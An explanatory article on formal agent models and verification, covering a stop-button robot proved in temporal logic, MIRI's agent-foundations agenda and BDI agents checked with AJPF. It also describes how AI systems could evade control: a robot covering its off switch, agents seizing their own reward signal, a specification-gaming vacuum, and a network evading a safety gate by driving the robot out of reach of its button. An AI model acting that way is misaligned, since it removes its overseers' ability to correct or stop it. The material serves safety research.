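# Simplified formal models of agents and the verification of agent properties

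## Agents, models, properties and proofs

A simplified formal model of an agent, or agent model, is a mathematical description of something that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot, a trading program, or an AI system that nobody has built yet. It leaves out most real detail. The target system is the real system about which someone wants assurance. Researchers write agent models because target systems are often too large or too poorly understood to reason about as a whole. A short mathematical description can expose a design choice, such as the agent's goal, its beliefs, or its access to its own off switch, that is hard to find in a large body of code.

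Formal verification means proving, by deduction or by exhaustive checking, that a model or program has a stated property. It has worked on some serious software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. Such guarantees are the best-known use of formal methods, but *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes another, in which engineers write a formal model early in a project to find conflicting requirements and bad assumptions, without expecting a guarantee. People disagree about both uses of agent models. They differ on how much a proof about a simple agent can guarantee about a complicated one, and on whether designers can learn anything useful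 from the simple agent when it guarantees nothing.

### An agent as a rule from histories to actions

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard set-up, in which an agent picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and the cycle repeats. The record so far, a₁o₁a₂o₂ and so on, is the history. A policy is a function that maps every possible history to the next action or, in some versions, to probabilities over next actions. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an agent as simply a policy of this kind.

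This notion of an agent is deliberately minimal. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian separate the agent function, an abstract mapping from what the agent has perceived to what it does, from the agent program, which implements that mapping on some machine. Many programs can implement the same function, so a theorem about the function holds for all of them, however they work internally. The danger is that theorists then ask only whether a choice is right and overlook how much computation it takes. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that will find the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

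An environment model formally describes what an analysis assumes about everything outside the agent. A probabilistic environment model is a function from the history and the latest action to probabilities for the next observation. These probabilities can depend on any part of the history, so what the agent did in its first minute may affect what it sees a year later. The agent's own beliefs about the world can have the same mathematical form, and they can be wrong.

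The agent still needs a goal. A utility function assigns a number to each history (or, more loosely, to each outcome). A policy and an environment model together give every history a probability, so the utility has an expected value, and the modelled agent follows a policy that maximizes this value. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example small enough to work out by hand. At each step an agent chooses action 1 or action 2 and receives that number as a reward, but each time it chooses 2 there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Later rewards count for less, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

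- Always choosing 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.
- Always choosing 2 gives a one-half chance of collecting the first reward, a one-quarter chance of collecting the second, and so on. It is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

So the cautious policy beats the greedy one. The sums assign zero value to everything after the end, which is a substantive assumption. Once utility can be any function of the history, the modeller may have to decide what a history that ends is worth. Wyeth and Hutter mention earlier work on agents with negative rewards, which behave suicidally when ending scores zero.

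Rewards are a special case of utility, in which part of each observation is a number that the agent tries to make large. Everitt and colleagues note that any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as the one that takes its maximum value exactly when the latest action is the one the policy would have chosen. Saying that an agent maximises expected utility therefore rules out no behaviour unless the utility function is restricted.

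### What a verifier checks

To prove something about what an agent does, a verifier has to know the agent's policy but not the reasons behind it. The question is always whether the system model S, running in environment E, satisfies property P. A property is a precise statement about behaviour that is either true or false of a model or program. A specification is the set of properties that a system must have, written in a formal language.

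Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe two ways to check whether a system has a property. In deductive verification, one writes the system as a logical formula and derives the property from it. In model checking, one builds a model that defines every possible execution, and an algorithm checks the property against all of them. If the property fails, a model checker can typically produce a counterexample, which is an execution that breaks the property. A safety property requires a condition to hold in every state the system can reach. *k-Step Relative Inductive Generalization* (2010) states that if such a property fails, there is a finite sequence of states that starts in an initial state, follows the system's transitions and ends in a state where the condition is false. An engineer can replay this sequence to see what went wrong.

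The environment model usually differs here too. Instead of assigning probabilities, it often lists what may happen, and the property has to hold whatever happens. The standard model is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, the possible starting states, the steps between states, and a label on each state that records which basic facts are true there. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues explain that when a state has several possible successors, the branching can represent choices by the environment that the system does not control. A proof over such a model covers very rare cases as well as common ones, provided that the modeller included them.

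### A robot with a stop button

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a human who can press a robot's off switch and a robot that can disable it, and analyses the robot's incentives. The same concern motivates the idea of corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating anyone. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports the philosopher Elliott Thornley's narrower task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button and does not try to prevent or cause the pressing. The robot below is simpler than the agents in both papers because it has no utility function and only follows a policy that its designer wrote.

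At each step the robot either moves or halts, and it can also put a cover over its stop button. A person may press the button unless it is covered. A state records whether the robot is moving or halted, whether the button is pressed, and whether the cover is on. The button cannot be both pressed and covered, so only six of the eight combinations are possible. The robot starts moving, with the button uncovered and unpressed.

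The designer's policy is to halt if the button is pressed, to move otherwise, and never to touch the cover. The property to prove is "whenever the button is pressed, the robot is halted at the next step". In symbols:

G(pressed → X halted)

The notation comes from linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced as a specification language in 1977. A formula of this logic is true or false of an infinite sequence of states. "Pressed" and "halted" are basic facts, true or false in a single state. X means "next", so X halted is true at a step if the robot is halted one step later. The arrow means "if … then", and the statement it forms is false only when the first half is true and the second half is false. G means "globally", so what follows it must be true at this step and every later one. (Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write a circle for X and a square for G.) A system satisfies the formula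 if the formula is true of every sequence of states the system can produce.

The check starts from the initial state and repeatedly adds every state that can follow, until no new states appear. The cover is off in every state reached, because the policy never puts it on.

| State | Robot | Button | Policy's next action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moving | not pressed | move | 1, 2 |
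| 2 | moving | pressed | halt | 3, 4 |
| 3 | halted | not pressed | move | 1, 2 |
| 4 | halted | pressed | halt | 3, 4 |

The policy fixes what the robot does, and each state has two successors because the person may or may not press the button. From state 1 the system can stay in 1 or go to 2. From 2 the robot halts, which leads to 3 or 4. Neither leads to a new state, so these four are the only reachable states. The button is pressed in states 2 and 4, whose only successors are 3 and 4. The robot is halted in both successors, so the property holds.

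Checking eight transitions is enough to decide whether the property holds for runs of any length, because every run is a sequence of moves among these four states. A tester who pressed the button a million times would have better evidence that the physical button works, but would have checked only a sample of the possible runs.

Most real systems have far too many states to list, but the same result also has a short deductive proof that scales better. The proof needs a condition that is true at the start and that no step can break. *CIll* (2026), a paper on getting language models to suggest conditions that help with such proofs, gives the standard definition of an invariant of a system as a property that all states reachable from the initial ones satisfy. The stop-button formula concerns a state and its successor, so we add to each state one bit of memory for whether the button was pressed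 a step ago. The condition is now "if the button was pressed a step ago, the robot is halted". It is true at the start, when nobody has pressed the button, and every step preserves it because the policy responds to a press by halting.

Suppose the designer had required a stronger property, that the robot stays halted for good after a press, written G(pressed → X G halted). The same policy does not satisfy it. The run through states 1, 2, 3, 1 is a counterexample, because the person presses, the robot halts, the person lets go, and the robot drives off. A policy that halts if there is a press anywhere in the history would satisfy the property. This is allowed because policies can read the whole history, though the model then needs another bit of memory. A weaker property, G(pressed → F halted), uses F ("eventually") in place of X and would permit the robot to finish its rounds before stopping.

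### Verification and validation

Which of these formulas is right depends on what people need the button for, so the model checker cannot determine it. The original may be enough for someone who wants the robot to wait while a child crosses the room, but someone who wants a single press to end the day's work needs the stronger version.

Engineers use the term validation for checking that the stated property is the one people need. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, use the customary questions, "did I build the system right?" for verification and "did I build the right system?" for validation. They add that other authors define the terms differently, which regularly causes confusion. Russell and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can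 also empty its own container, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt and cleans it up again. Engineers could verify the robot against its requirement and find no fault, because the fault is in the requirement, which should have been about how clean the floor is.

In one of Dennis and Fisher's projects, a robot shares a space with a person who may be walking towards danger. A supervising program picks among two or three candidate tasks by ranking them under Asimov's three laws of robotics (protect humans, obey them, preserve yourself, in that order). A model checker went through every possible combination of rankings and confirmed, for instance, that the program picks a task that violates the self-preservation law only if all the others violate one of the higher laws. This verified the program against the chosen ethical preferences, but Dennis and Fisher say they did not validate whether those preferences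 matched what the people affected value.

A verification theorem also holds only under a condition. Russell and colleagues give the general form as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." Sometimes the condition is part of the formula. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a robot that must keep returning to one region of a floor and must eventually go to another whenever it receives a PARK signal. Their formula requires this only if the signal is off infinitely often. If PARK stays on forever, the formula is true whatever the robot does. In the stop-button model, the condition is less visible because it is built into what the modeller allowed to happen at each step.

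The proof about the stop button is correct, but assurance about a real robot could still fail in three ways. First, the model may not match the system, for example if the motors need two steps to brake and the table gives them one. The main tool against this mismatch is refinement, a proved relation between an abstract model and a more detailed one. Second, the environment model may not match the world, for example if the modeller assumed a level floor but the robot locks its wheels on an icy ramp. Third, the property may not match the need, since a policy that covers the button at the first step satisfies the same formula.

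## The case for understanding an idealised agent first

When the stop-button proof began, the designer already knew what the button was for, could list the robot's states, and had written its policy in one sentence. Nobody can yet do the same for an AI system that reasons better than people. Some researchers therefore think the first job is to work out what such a system ought to do, using models simple enough to reason about clearly. The best-known attempt came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California.

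In their research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) worried that a machine could pass extensive tests and still behave badly in situations its programmers had never imagined. They argued that to be justified in trusting it, people need a formal understanding of precisely what problem the system should solve and precisely why one should expect this system to solve it. Nobody can explain why a system works before it exists, but researchers can already study the problem it should solve. Soares and Fallenstein expected this work to help whether smarter-than-human machines were ten years away or a hundred.

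Formal verification mostly has to wait. Soares and Fallenstein call it "absolutely crucial" in the design of extremely reliable programs but leave it out of their agenda, mainly because an active community was already working on it. They wanted neglected problems that people could make progress on immediately and that mattered for AI safety in particular. They also wanted problems that could not safely be left to a future AI, since an AI with a reason to deceive its programmers should not be relied on to remove that reason.

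Their comparison of a drone with a general suggests a further reason. Existing techniques could verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying an artificial general that runs an entire war would be a different problem, because a general can devise unexpected strategies. Nobody has a specification for the general equivalent to the drone's rules of engagement.

### Chess, and a circuit that became a radio

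Soares and Fallenstein's main analogy is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay arguing that the Mechanical Turk, a machine that supposedly played chess, had to be a hoax. He reasoned that gears can carry out the calculations in Charles Babbage's machine because each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, he argued, no move follows necessarily from the position on the board, and even if the machine's own moves did, the opponent's would not. The Turk was a hoax, but Poe was wrong to conclude that a machine could not play chess.

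Claude Shannon supplied the missing idea in 1950. In his method, a program lists every legal move from the current position, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play has ended in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards, giving each position the value of the best position that can follow if it is the program's turn, and the worst if it is the opponent's. This gives perfect play. It also answers Poe, because the program doesn't need to predict the opponent's move if it has considered all of them.

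No computer can build the whole game tree, and Deep Blue did not try to when it beat the world champion more than four decades later. But a practical program's score for a position is an estimate of the value a full search would give, so a programmer who knows about the tree can ask when the estimate goes wrong. Soares and Fallenstein say that without the tree, it would be hard to justify confidence in any chess heuristic.

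The analogy is weaker in one respect, because chess players knew what counts as checkmate long before Shannon, whereas researchers still lack, among other things, a comparable definition of a machine that benefits people. Soares and Fallenstein also concede that engineers have often built things first and found the theory later, but they argue that this order is too risky when mistakes can kill people.

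One argument against relying on thorough testing alone draws on a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell. They used a genetic algorithm (a search that repeatedly varies candidate designs and keeps the better ones) to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits generated no signal of its own, but used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Suppose the experimenters had wanted a design that works on any board, and had tested candidates on a simulated board with only the features they thought relevant. The simulation would not have included radio reception, so they would not have noticed that a search on real hardware could fail in this way.

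This is good evidence that a search can exploit something its designers left out. It is less clearly evidence for formal models, because a mathematical model of the board with the same omission would not have predicted the radio either. Soares and Fallenstein want theory to explain why the search should produce only acceptable solutions, rather than to provide a more complete list of the board's features.

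### The unlimited-computer test

To find out which parts of the theory are missing, Soares proposes a test in *MIRI's Approach*, a post that MIRI published in 2015. He asks what people would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler, for instance if they had a computer the size of Jupiter and a very simple goal. Some AI problems pass this test easily. Imagine an indestructible box that shows a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. With enough computing power, a program could learn to answer well as follows:

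1. Treat every possible program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about how the box works.
2. Throw out the hypotheses that disagree with what the box has done so far, and give simpler ones more weight.
3. Choose the answers that the remaining hypotheses predict will score highest.

This procedure is far too slow to use, but it fully describes a solution, and the remaining work is to make it practical. It is a bounded version of AIXI, a model of an ideal reward-maximising agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000. The box has to be indestructible because the program searches only for high scores. If it could open the box and change the scoring, that would count as a solution.

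Suppose the Jupiter-sized computer now has some robotic factories and the task of making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. There is no box to hand out scores, so the program has to predict what the world would look like after each plan and measure how much diamond the predicted world contains. But its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that output predicted sensor readings, and nothing in them is labelled "carbon". Even if a programmer found the carbon in one hypothesis, the program might later switch to a better one whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, and it would have to find the diamond again. Soares argues that more computing power would not have helped, because nobody knew how to write this program at any speed.

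A programmer could give a supervisor a button to reward the machine whenever it seems to be making diamond. Brute force can solve this version of the task, but the machine's goal is now to receive the reward.

Readers of the post objected that the test might pick out the wrong problems. Jacob Cannell argued that modern machine learning resembles computer graphics, where everything is an approximation and people judge methods by experiment, so an ideal solution is a poor guide to a workable one. Another commenter suggested that the diamond puzzle comes from imagining an agent with a single, fully detailed model of the world. In this commenter's view, an agent with limited resources would switch between rough and detailed models, and would build the detailed ones around whatever its goals already referred to.

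Soares replied that he was not looking for exact solutions, and pointed to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned with large collections of ad hoc rules. Their builders could also have said that the problem was too messy for theory, but Judea Pearl and others later developed probabilistic graphical models, which replaced a whole class of those rules. Cannell answered that graphical models took over only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks displaced hand-written systems in most others.

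Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to explain the algorithm. The alternative, he told Cannell, was that the programmer would have no idea because the system was just a big neural net after a long training run. So far the alternative looks closer to the truth, which counts against the 2015 forecast. It doesn't show that the missing theory was unnecessary, because Soares was concerned with whether people could trust such a system and never claimed that nobody could build one.

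### Choices that a written model exposes

The diamond puzzle became apparent because Soares tried to say exactly what the program would do. Even the standard set-up of actions and observations contains several choices that are easy to miss until someone writes them down.

The utility function scores histories, so two worlds that look the same to the agent always get the same score. If it gives a high score when the agent's camera shows diamond, a good photograph scores as well as a real diamond. Soares and Fallenstein argue that measuring how well an agent would do in reality requires scoring what happens in the environment. That requires a way to find the things people care about inside the agent's model, which is the diamond problem again.

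The agent also needs a prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it has seen anything. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every computable environment and favours the simple ones. In the usual version, a hypothesis that takes n bits to write down gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ. If one hypothesis is three bits longer than another, it starts with an eighth of the shorter one's weight. The two become equally likely once the longer one has assigned the observed data eight times the probability that the shorter one did. No evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. Soares gives this as an example of how theory is useful, because someone who understands priors can check which hypotheses have zero weight and find out what a system is unable to learn.

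Solomonoff's prior has a gap of this kind, because its hypotheses describe worlds that send the agent observations from outside, and none of them includes the agent's own computation as part of the world. A real agent runs on a computer that is in the world and can be switched off. Fixing the model would require specifying which possible worlds contain a given program and what it means for one of those worlds to be simpler than another. Soares and Fallenstein list both as open problems.

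The least obvious choice is how to define what the agent could do. A deterministic program will take exactly one action, so for it to compare the available actions and take the best, the model has to define what would have happened if the same program had done something else. Suppose such a program plays against an exact copy of itself, and each player can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each. If both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

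If the modeller holds the copy's move fixed, defecting always scores one point more (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). But the copy will make the same move, so the only possible scores are 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the first calculation picks the wrong action. They don't claim to have a general replacement, and they ask what should happen if the other program matches the agent's move only 98% of the time. Weighting the outcomes by that figure gives 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 for cooperating and 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04 for defecting. It is an open question whether this is the right way to work out what "would" happen, and a programmer who never wrote the model down could build in an answer by accident.

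Ordinary probability theory also assumes that an agent who knows exactly which complicated machine is inside a box already knows what the machine will do, however long that would take to work out. Real reasoners often know the machine but not the result. The unlimited-computer test hides this problem, which is a reason to take the commenters' complaint about limited resources seriously. Soares and Fallenstein did make reasoning under this kind of uncertainty one of their research topics. Another was how an agent could come to trust a more capable successor, where a result in logic called Löb's theorem is an obstacle.

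### Studying agents that nobody has built

In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard call this kind of work exploratory engineering, a term they take from Eric Drexler. They note that formal methods and testing apply only to particular systems that already exist, whereas exploratory engineering works out what known laws imply about devices that people can't make yet. In 1959, for example, the physicist Richard Feynman argued that the laws of physics allow the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to be written on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead. Researchers have likewise found algorithms and error-correction methods for quantum computers more advanced than anyone can build.

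In AI, the mathematical structure of an agent takes the place of physical law. A theorem that holds for every agent that maximises a reward from its environment also holds for such agents that nobody has designed. AIXI is uncomputable, so Muehlhauser and Hibbard use versions of it that a computer could run in principle. They report results on when such agents seize control of their own reward signal. They also report a result by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who showed that if the environment can alter an agent's memory, then in some situations the simplest agent that acts at random can outperform the most intelligent possible deterministic one. The usual model can't represent that result because it keeps the agent's memory out of the environment's reach.

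The comparison with physics makes the AI work look somewhat stronger than it is. Feynman could rely on laws that many experiments had confirmed and that every device has to obey, whereas nobody has confirmed that future AI systems will be reward maximisers. Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledge that AIXI-like models might never lead to useful designs, but defend them as a way to spot problems early. They cite as precedent Butler Lampson, who in 1973 used theoretical models to identify the "confinement problem" in computer security, which later researchers addressed.

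Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, has described how one might get from such models to a real system. Researchers would begin with purely theoretical models, then develop models that combine theory with experiment. Engineers would then track the differences between model and reality, and make sure that each is small enough or doesn't matter. At the end, they would use formal verification as one of many ways to test the product, and arrange the tests so that each is safe to run even if the system still has bugs. At any stage, people might return to an earlier one because of what they find.

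For the stop-button robot, the theoretical model is the four-state table, in which the robot halts one step after a press. Experiments would measure how long the real motors take to brake on different floors. An engineer would then set the step length to the slowest braking time plus a margin, so that the real robot would also halt within one step.

Kosoy expects the theorems to rest on broad assumptions, such as that computation has limits and that people are approximately rational, and not to be about a particular set of training data. The theorems would be only as good as those assumptions. Kosoy also expects developers to choose designs that make proofs easier, instead of taking the most capable design and trying to prove something about it afterwards. That may be the most demanding part of the plan, because developers would have to let the theory influence what they build.

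### What became of MIRI's programme

According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the institute concentrated on agent models from 2013 until 2017, when it switched to research that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this newer research had "largely failed". His verdict did not cover the agent-models team, which continued at the same size, with no effort by MIRI to expand it.

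By 2023 MIRI's leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment research of any kind would succeed in time. They made policy and public communication the priority, and MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) restated this. Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote to the strategy update. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research, partly so that it could use its experience with agent models to develop theoretical frameworks to help regulators.

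In June MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. It said this was because AI had advanced quickly and because Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, but decided against both. In August Abram Demski (2024), a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding.

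MIRI's stated reason concerns speed, and it leaves open whether the 2014 argument was right about what people need to understand. But the argument for putting theory first assumed that the theory could be ready before the machines were, and the people who had made it stopped believing this. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion, later called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. He was describing its influence on other researchers, and did not mention any system that was safer as a result.

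The work continues on a small scale. Wyeth and Hutter's 2025 paper on what an agent should assume when its interaction might end belongs to the AIXI tradition, and the 2026 paper on the shutdown problem takes up a puzzle from Soares and Fallenstein's agenda. In December 2025, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues invited applications for a five-day conference on the mathematics of agency, planned for March 2026 at Carnegie Mellon University with about 35 people (*Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*).

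In a funding proposal on Manifund, Kosoy and Alex Appel describe a project that partly concerns agents that have to learn about other agents. Classical learning theory typically guarantees good results only if the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, and those hypotheses usually don't include an accurate model of another agent as complicated as the learner. Kosoy and Appel are looking for a theory of learning that still gives guarantees in that case.

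## The case for building systems around a part that can be proved

MIRI's researchers mostly left formal verification for later. Other researchers want the proof to be part of the design from the start, and to cover the program that runs, or at least a program that controls what runs. In 2021, Koen Holtman, an independent AI safety researcher who worked on formal methods at Eindhoven in the 1990s, argued for starting early. He borrowed the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's slogan that programmers should design proof and program "hand in hand". The programmer begins with a mathematical specification and writes the code and its correctness proof together, often using the next line of the proof to work out which lines of code to add. Holtman contrasted this with running a theorem prover on existing code, which he thought would work badly on millions of lines put together by trial and error.

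The stop-button robot is a small example. It had to remember past presses to stay halted permanently after one. A designer who starts with the proof discovers this before there is a faulty program to debug, because the proof cannot be completed until the program has a variable that records presses and a line that halts the robot when the variable is set.

A researcher who argued with Holtman thought that specifying alignment would be about as hard as settling whether P equals NP. He added that distributed algorithms, where formal methods have done well, are simpler than many student projects and still very hard to prove correct. Holtman answered that researchers should choose a few useful safety properties instead of trying to specify all human goals in one step. He also pointed out that most of the code on a modern airliner runs the entertainment system, while the safety-critical parts are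 much smaller and run separately, which helps make proofs about them possible. He wanted researchers to spend a couple of years now on safety mechanisms whose properties hold whatever learning algorithm a developer uses, so that developers could add them cheaply later. His critic doubted that companies would accept any delay to guard against a danger they didn't believe in.

Holtman also argued that AI programs are easier to verify than they look, because a few lines of pseudocode can describe a modern learning algorithm. That is true of the training code, but the trained system's behavior depends on a huge collection of learned numbers that nobody can predict from the short program. The comparison with aircraft seems more promising, because it allows engineers to leave the learned part unproved and prove properties of something smaller.

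### A decision-maker that a model checker can examine

Many autonomous machines already have a suitable division between a control system, which keeps the vehicle steady, and a separate program, which makes the choices that a human pilot or operator would otherwise make. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) write the second program as a BDI agent. BDI stands for beliefs (the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be wrong), desires (its long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is actively pursuing).

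They use a programming language called Gwendolen, in which a programmer writes the agent's plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. In one plan for a search-and-rescue robot, the trigger is the goal of leaving the area. The guard requires the robot to believe that there is no human on its current square and that it has yet to check some other square. The body marks the current square as empty and moves the robot to the unchecked one.

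A Gwendolen program runs inside an interpreter written in Java. The model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs that interpreter on a Java virtual machine that can return to any point where the execution could have gone differently and try the alternative. It continues until it has covered every possible execution. AJPF therefore checks the same program that will make the decisions, so nobody has to show that a separate model matches the code. This is typically much slower than checking a hand-made model.

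The properties are written in temporal logic with extra operators for what the agent believes, wants, intends and has just done. If B means "the agent believes", a verifier can replace G ¬bad ("nothing bad ever happens") with G B ¬bad ("the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening"). The verifier then doesn't have to model most of the world, only the information that might reach the agent. Dennis and colleagues let any combination of information reach it, including some that make little sense, such as reports in a cruise-control example that the driver was braking and accelerating at the same time.

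A proof about an agent's beliefs can support conclusions about the world if we add explicit assumptions. AJPF verified that if the rescue robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited every square of a three-by-three grid. Suppose that its motors and sensors are accurate and that a person is lying still on one square. If the robot never saw the person, it would eventually reach that square and its sensors would show the person, which is a contradiction. So the robot finds the person. The argument fails if the person can move, because the two might keep missing each other, so Dennis and colleagues had to state explicitly that the person stays still.

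### The satellite study

The same team then verified code from a satellite project, which the developers had not written with verification in mind. By Holtman's standard this was checking after the fact, but the developers had already separated decision-making from control. Each satellite had to take its position in a formation in low Earth orbit and switch to a spare fuel line if one ruptured. One component steered the satellite and another calculated routes. A third, the abstraction engine, turned measurements such as fuel pressure into statements such as "the x thruster is broken".

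Dennis and colleagues left all three components out of the model and kept only the program that made the decisions. They read the abstraction engine's code and found four kinds of statement it could pass on, covering whether the satellite was close to a position, whether a thruster was broken, which fuel line a thruster was using, and which plan would take the satellite to its position. The decision program never inspected a plan's contents, so one placeholder could stand for all plans. The researchers also assumed that reasoning takes no time, so new information could arrive only when the agent acted.

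| Property of the decision program | Failures allowed | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If planning and the plan both succeed, it eventually believes it is holding the middle position | none | 33 | 10 s |
| If planning succeeds, it eventually believes it is holding its position, or it believes a thruster is broken | x, y and z thrusters | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |
| If planning, the plan and repairs all succeed, it eventually believes it is holding its position | x thruster only | 2,890 | 7 min |
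| If four satellites all respond, their leader eventually believes they are in a line | none | 1,381 | 18 min |

These problems are small by the standards of model checking, but they already strained the method. When the researchers tried to include the y and z thrusters in the third property, the checker could not build the model in a reasonable time.

The developers had already tested the software in simulation, with a "gremlin" program that broke hardware at chosen moments, and on a physical rig where people could push the satellites off course. Model checking still found situations that the agent's plans did not handle, mostly because information was changing very quickly. In one, the satellite had already aborted its manoeuvre when it learned that another thruster had broken. In another, a thruster that it had repaired was reporting a fault again. The team wrote extra plans for these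 cases. This is good evidence that an exhaustive search of even one component can find awkward timings that testers don't think to try.

Dennis and colleagues' satellite study is weaker evidence that the properties were the right ones. They describe one property as requiring that the leader never believes it has assigned a satellite to two positions at once. The printed formula forbids only the combination of left, middle and right, so a leader that believed it had assigned one satellite to both left and middle would still satisfy it. This may be a misprint, but AJPF could verify either version, so someone has to notice the difference.

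The larger gap is between what the agent believes and what is true. In the cruise-control example, another team had already proved that a car following certain rules would not hit the car in front. Dennis and colleagues proved that their agent accelerates only when it believes it is at a safe distance. The two results combine well if something else calculates the safe distance correctly. If that calculation left out how far the car travels before it reacts (15 metres at 30 metres per second with a half-second delay), the agent would still pass every check. David Jilk objects to layered designs on these grounds, arguing that they conflate an agent's intentions with outcomes. Dennis and colleagues accept that their guarantees cover decisions, not external effects. They hope eventually to prove probabilistic statements, for instance about an agent whose sensors are right 98% of the time.

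*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes the same split for a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store and measures radiation near steel drums. A BDI agent would choose the route, and machine learning would handle only narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in camera images. Because the agent's reasons are explicit, an inspector could ask why it can't go to a certain waypoint, and the agent would try out the instruction internally and report the rule that stopped it. The team had not yet implemented the design. It would suit a cautious industry, but someone would have to write all the rover's plans in advance, or at least store any learned plans where the agent and its explainer could read them.

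### A gate in front of an unverified agent

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts an autonomous spacecraft, which follows branching mission plans that people prepared, with an agent that plans its actions at run time from a goal and whatever tools it has. Agents built on language models are of the second kind. Checking all their plans beforehand is impossible because most of the plans don't exist yet. An alternative is to leave the agent unverified and prove properties of a small program that allows or blocks its actions.

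Suppose a large neural network now controls the stop-button robot, with a short program between the network and the motors. The program halts the robot while someone is pressing the button, discards any command to cover the button, and otherwise passes on the network's commands. In states 1 and 3, where nobody is pressing, the robot may now either move or halt, so any of the four states can come next. In states 2 and 4 it has to halt, so only 3 and 4 can come next. A model checker now has twelve transitions to examine instead of eight, and G(pressed → X halted) still holds. The proof doesn't depend on what the network does, so it covers a badly trained network and even a hostile one.

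The proof assumes that the network has no other route to the motors, that the button's sensor works, and that the robot can always stop within one step. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of halting, so its gate would need some other action that is always safe. The network could also defeat the purpose of the button without breaking the rule, by driving the robot into a locked room where nobody can reach the button. The gate would allow every command on the way there, because each one is an ordinary command to move.

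The gate also can't make the robot useful. If the network always proposes halting, the robot satisfies the property but does no work. A guarantee that work gets done would have to include a claim about the network.

Language-model agents act mainly by calling tools, such as a database search or an email program, so a gate can inspect those calls. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli, 2026) describes a proposal for such a gate that Meijer made the same year. The agent first writes its plan as structured data that includes the tool calls and the branches between them. Before the plan runs, a checker tests it against conditions that must hold before and after each step, and traces where data could go. The checker can reject a plan that would let confidential data pass from a retrieval tool to one that communicates with outsiders.

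For example, a plan might read a salary file, summarise it and email the summary to a supplier. The checker labels the file confidential, and gives the same label to anything the agent produces from it. It can then reject the plan without analysing the summary's content. This works only if people have labelled the files correctly, each tool does only what it is described as doing, and the agent can't act outside the checked plan. The same rule would block a harmless message that the file is now up to date, if the agent wrote it after reading the file. Agents of the kind Foster describes also revise their plans as they go, so the checker would have to check every revision.

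Most safeguards in commercial use are much less rigorous than this. Flandre and colleagues compared ten platforms for building language-model agents and found that nine provide checks while the agent is running. The usual check is a guardrail, an extra model that screens inputs and outputs. The guardrail may itself be a small language model, which can make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent and be manipulated by the same inputs, so nobody has proved what it will block.

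Guardrails can also miss faults in how a system's parts fit together, because they check content. Flandre and colleagues give the example of an automated process for settling disputes on Wikipedia. It allows banned users to appeal, but the ban stops them from writing on any page, including the one where they would have to appeal. Every message in this process could be acceptable, so a guardrail might not catch the fault.

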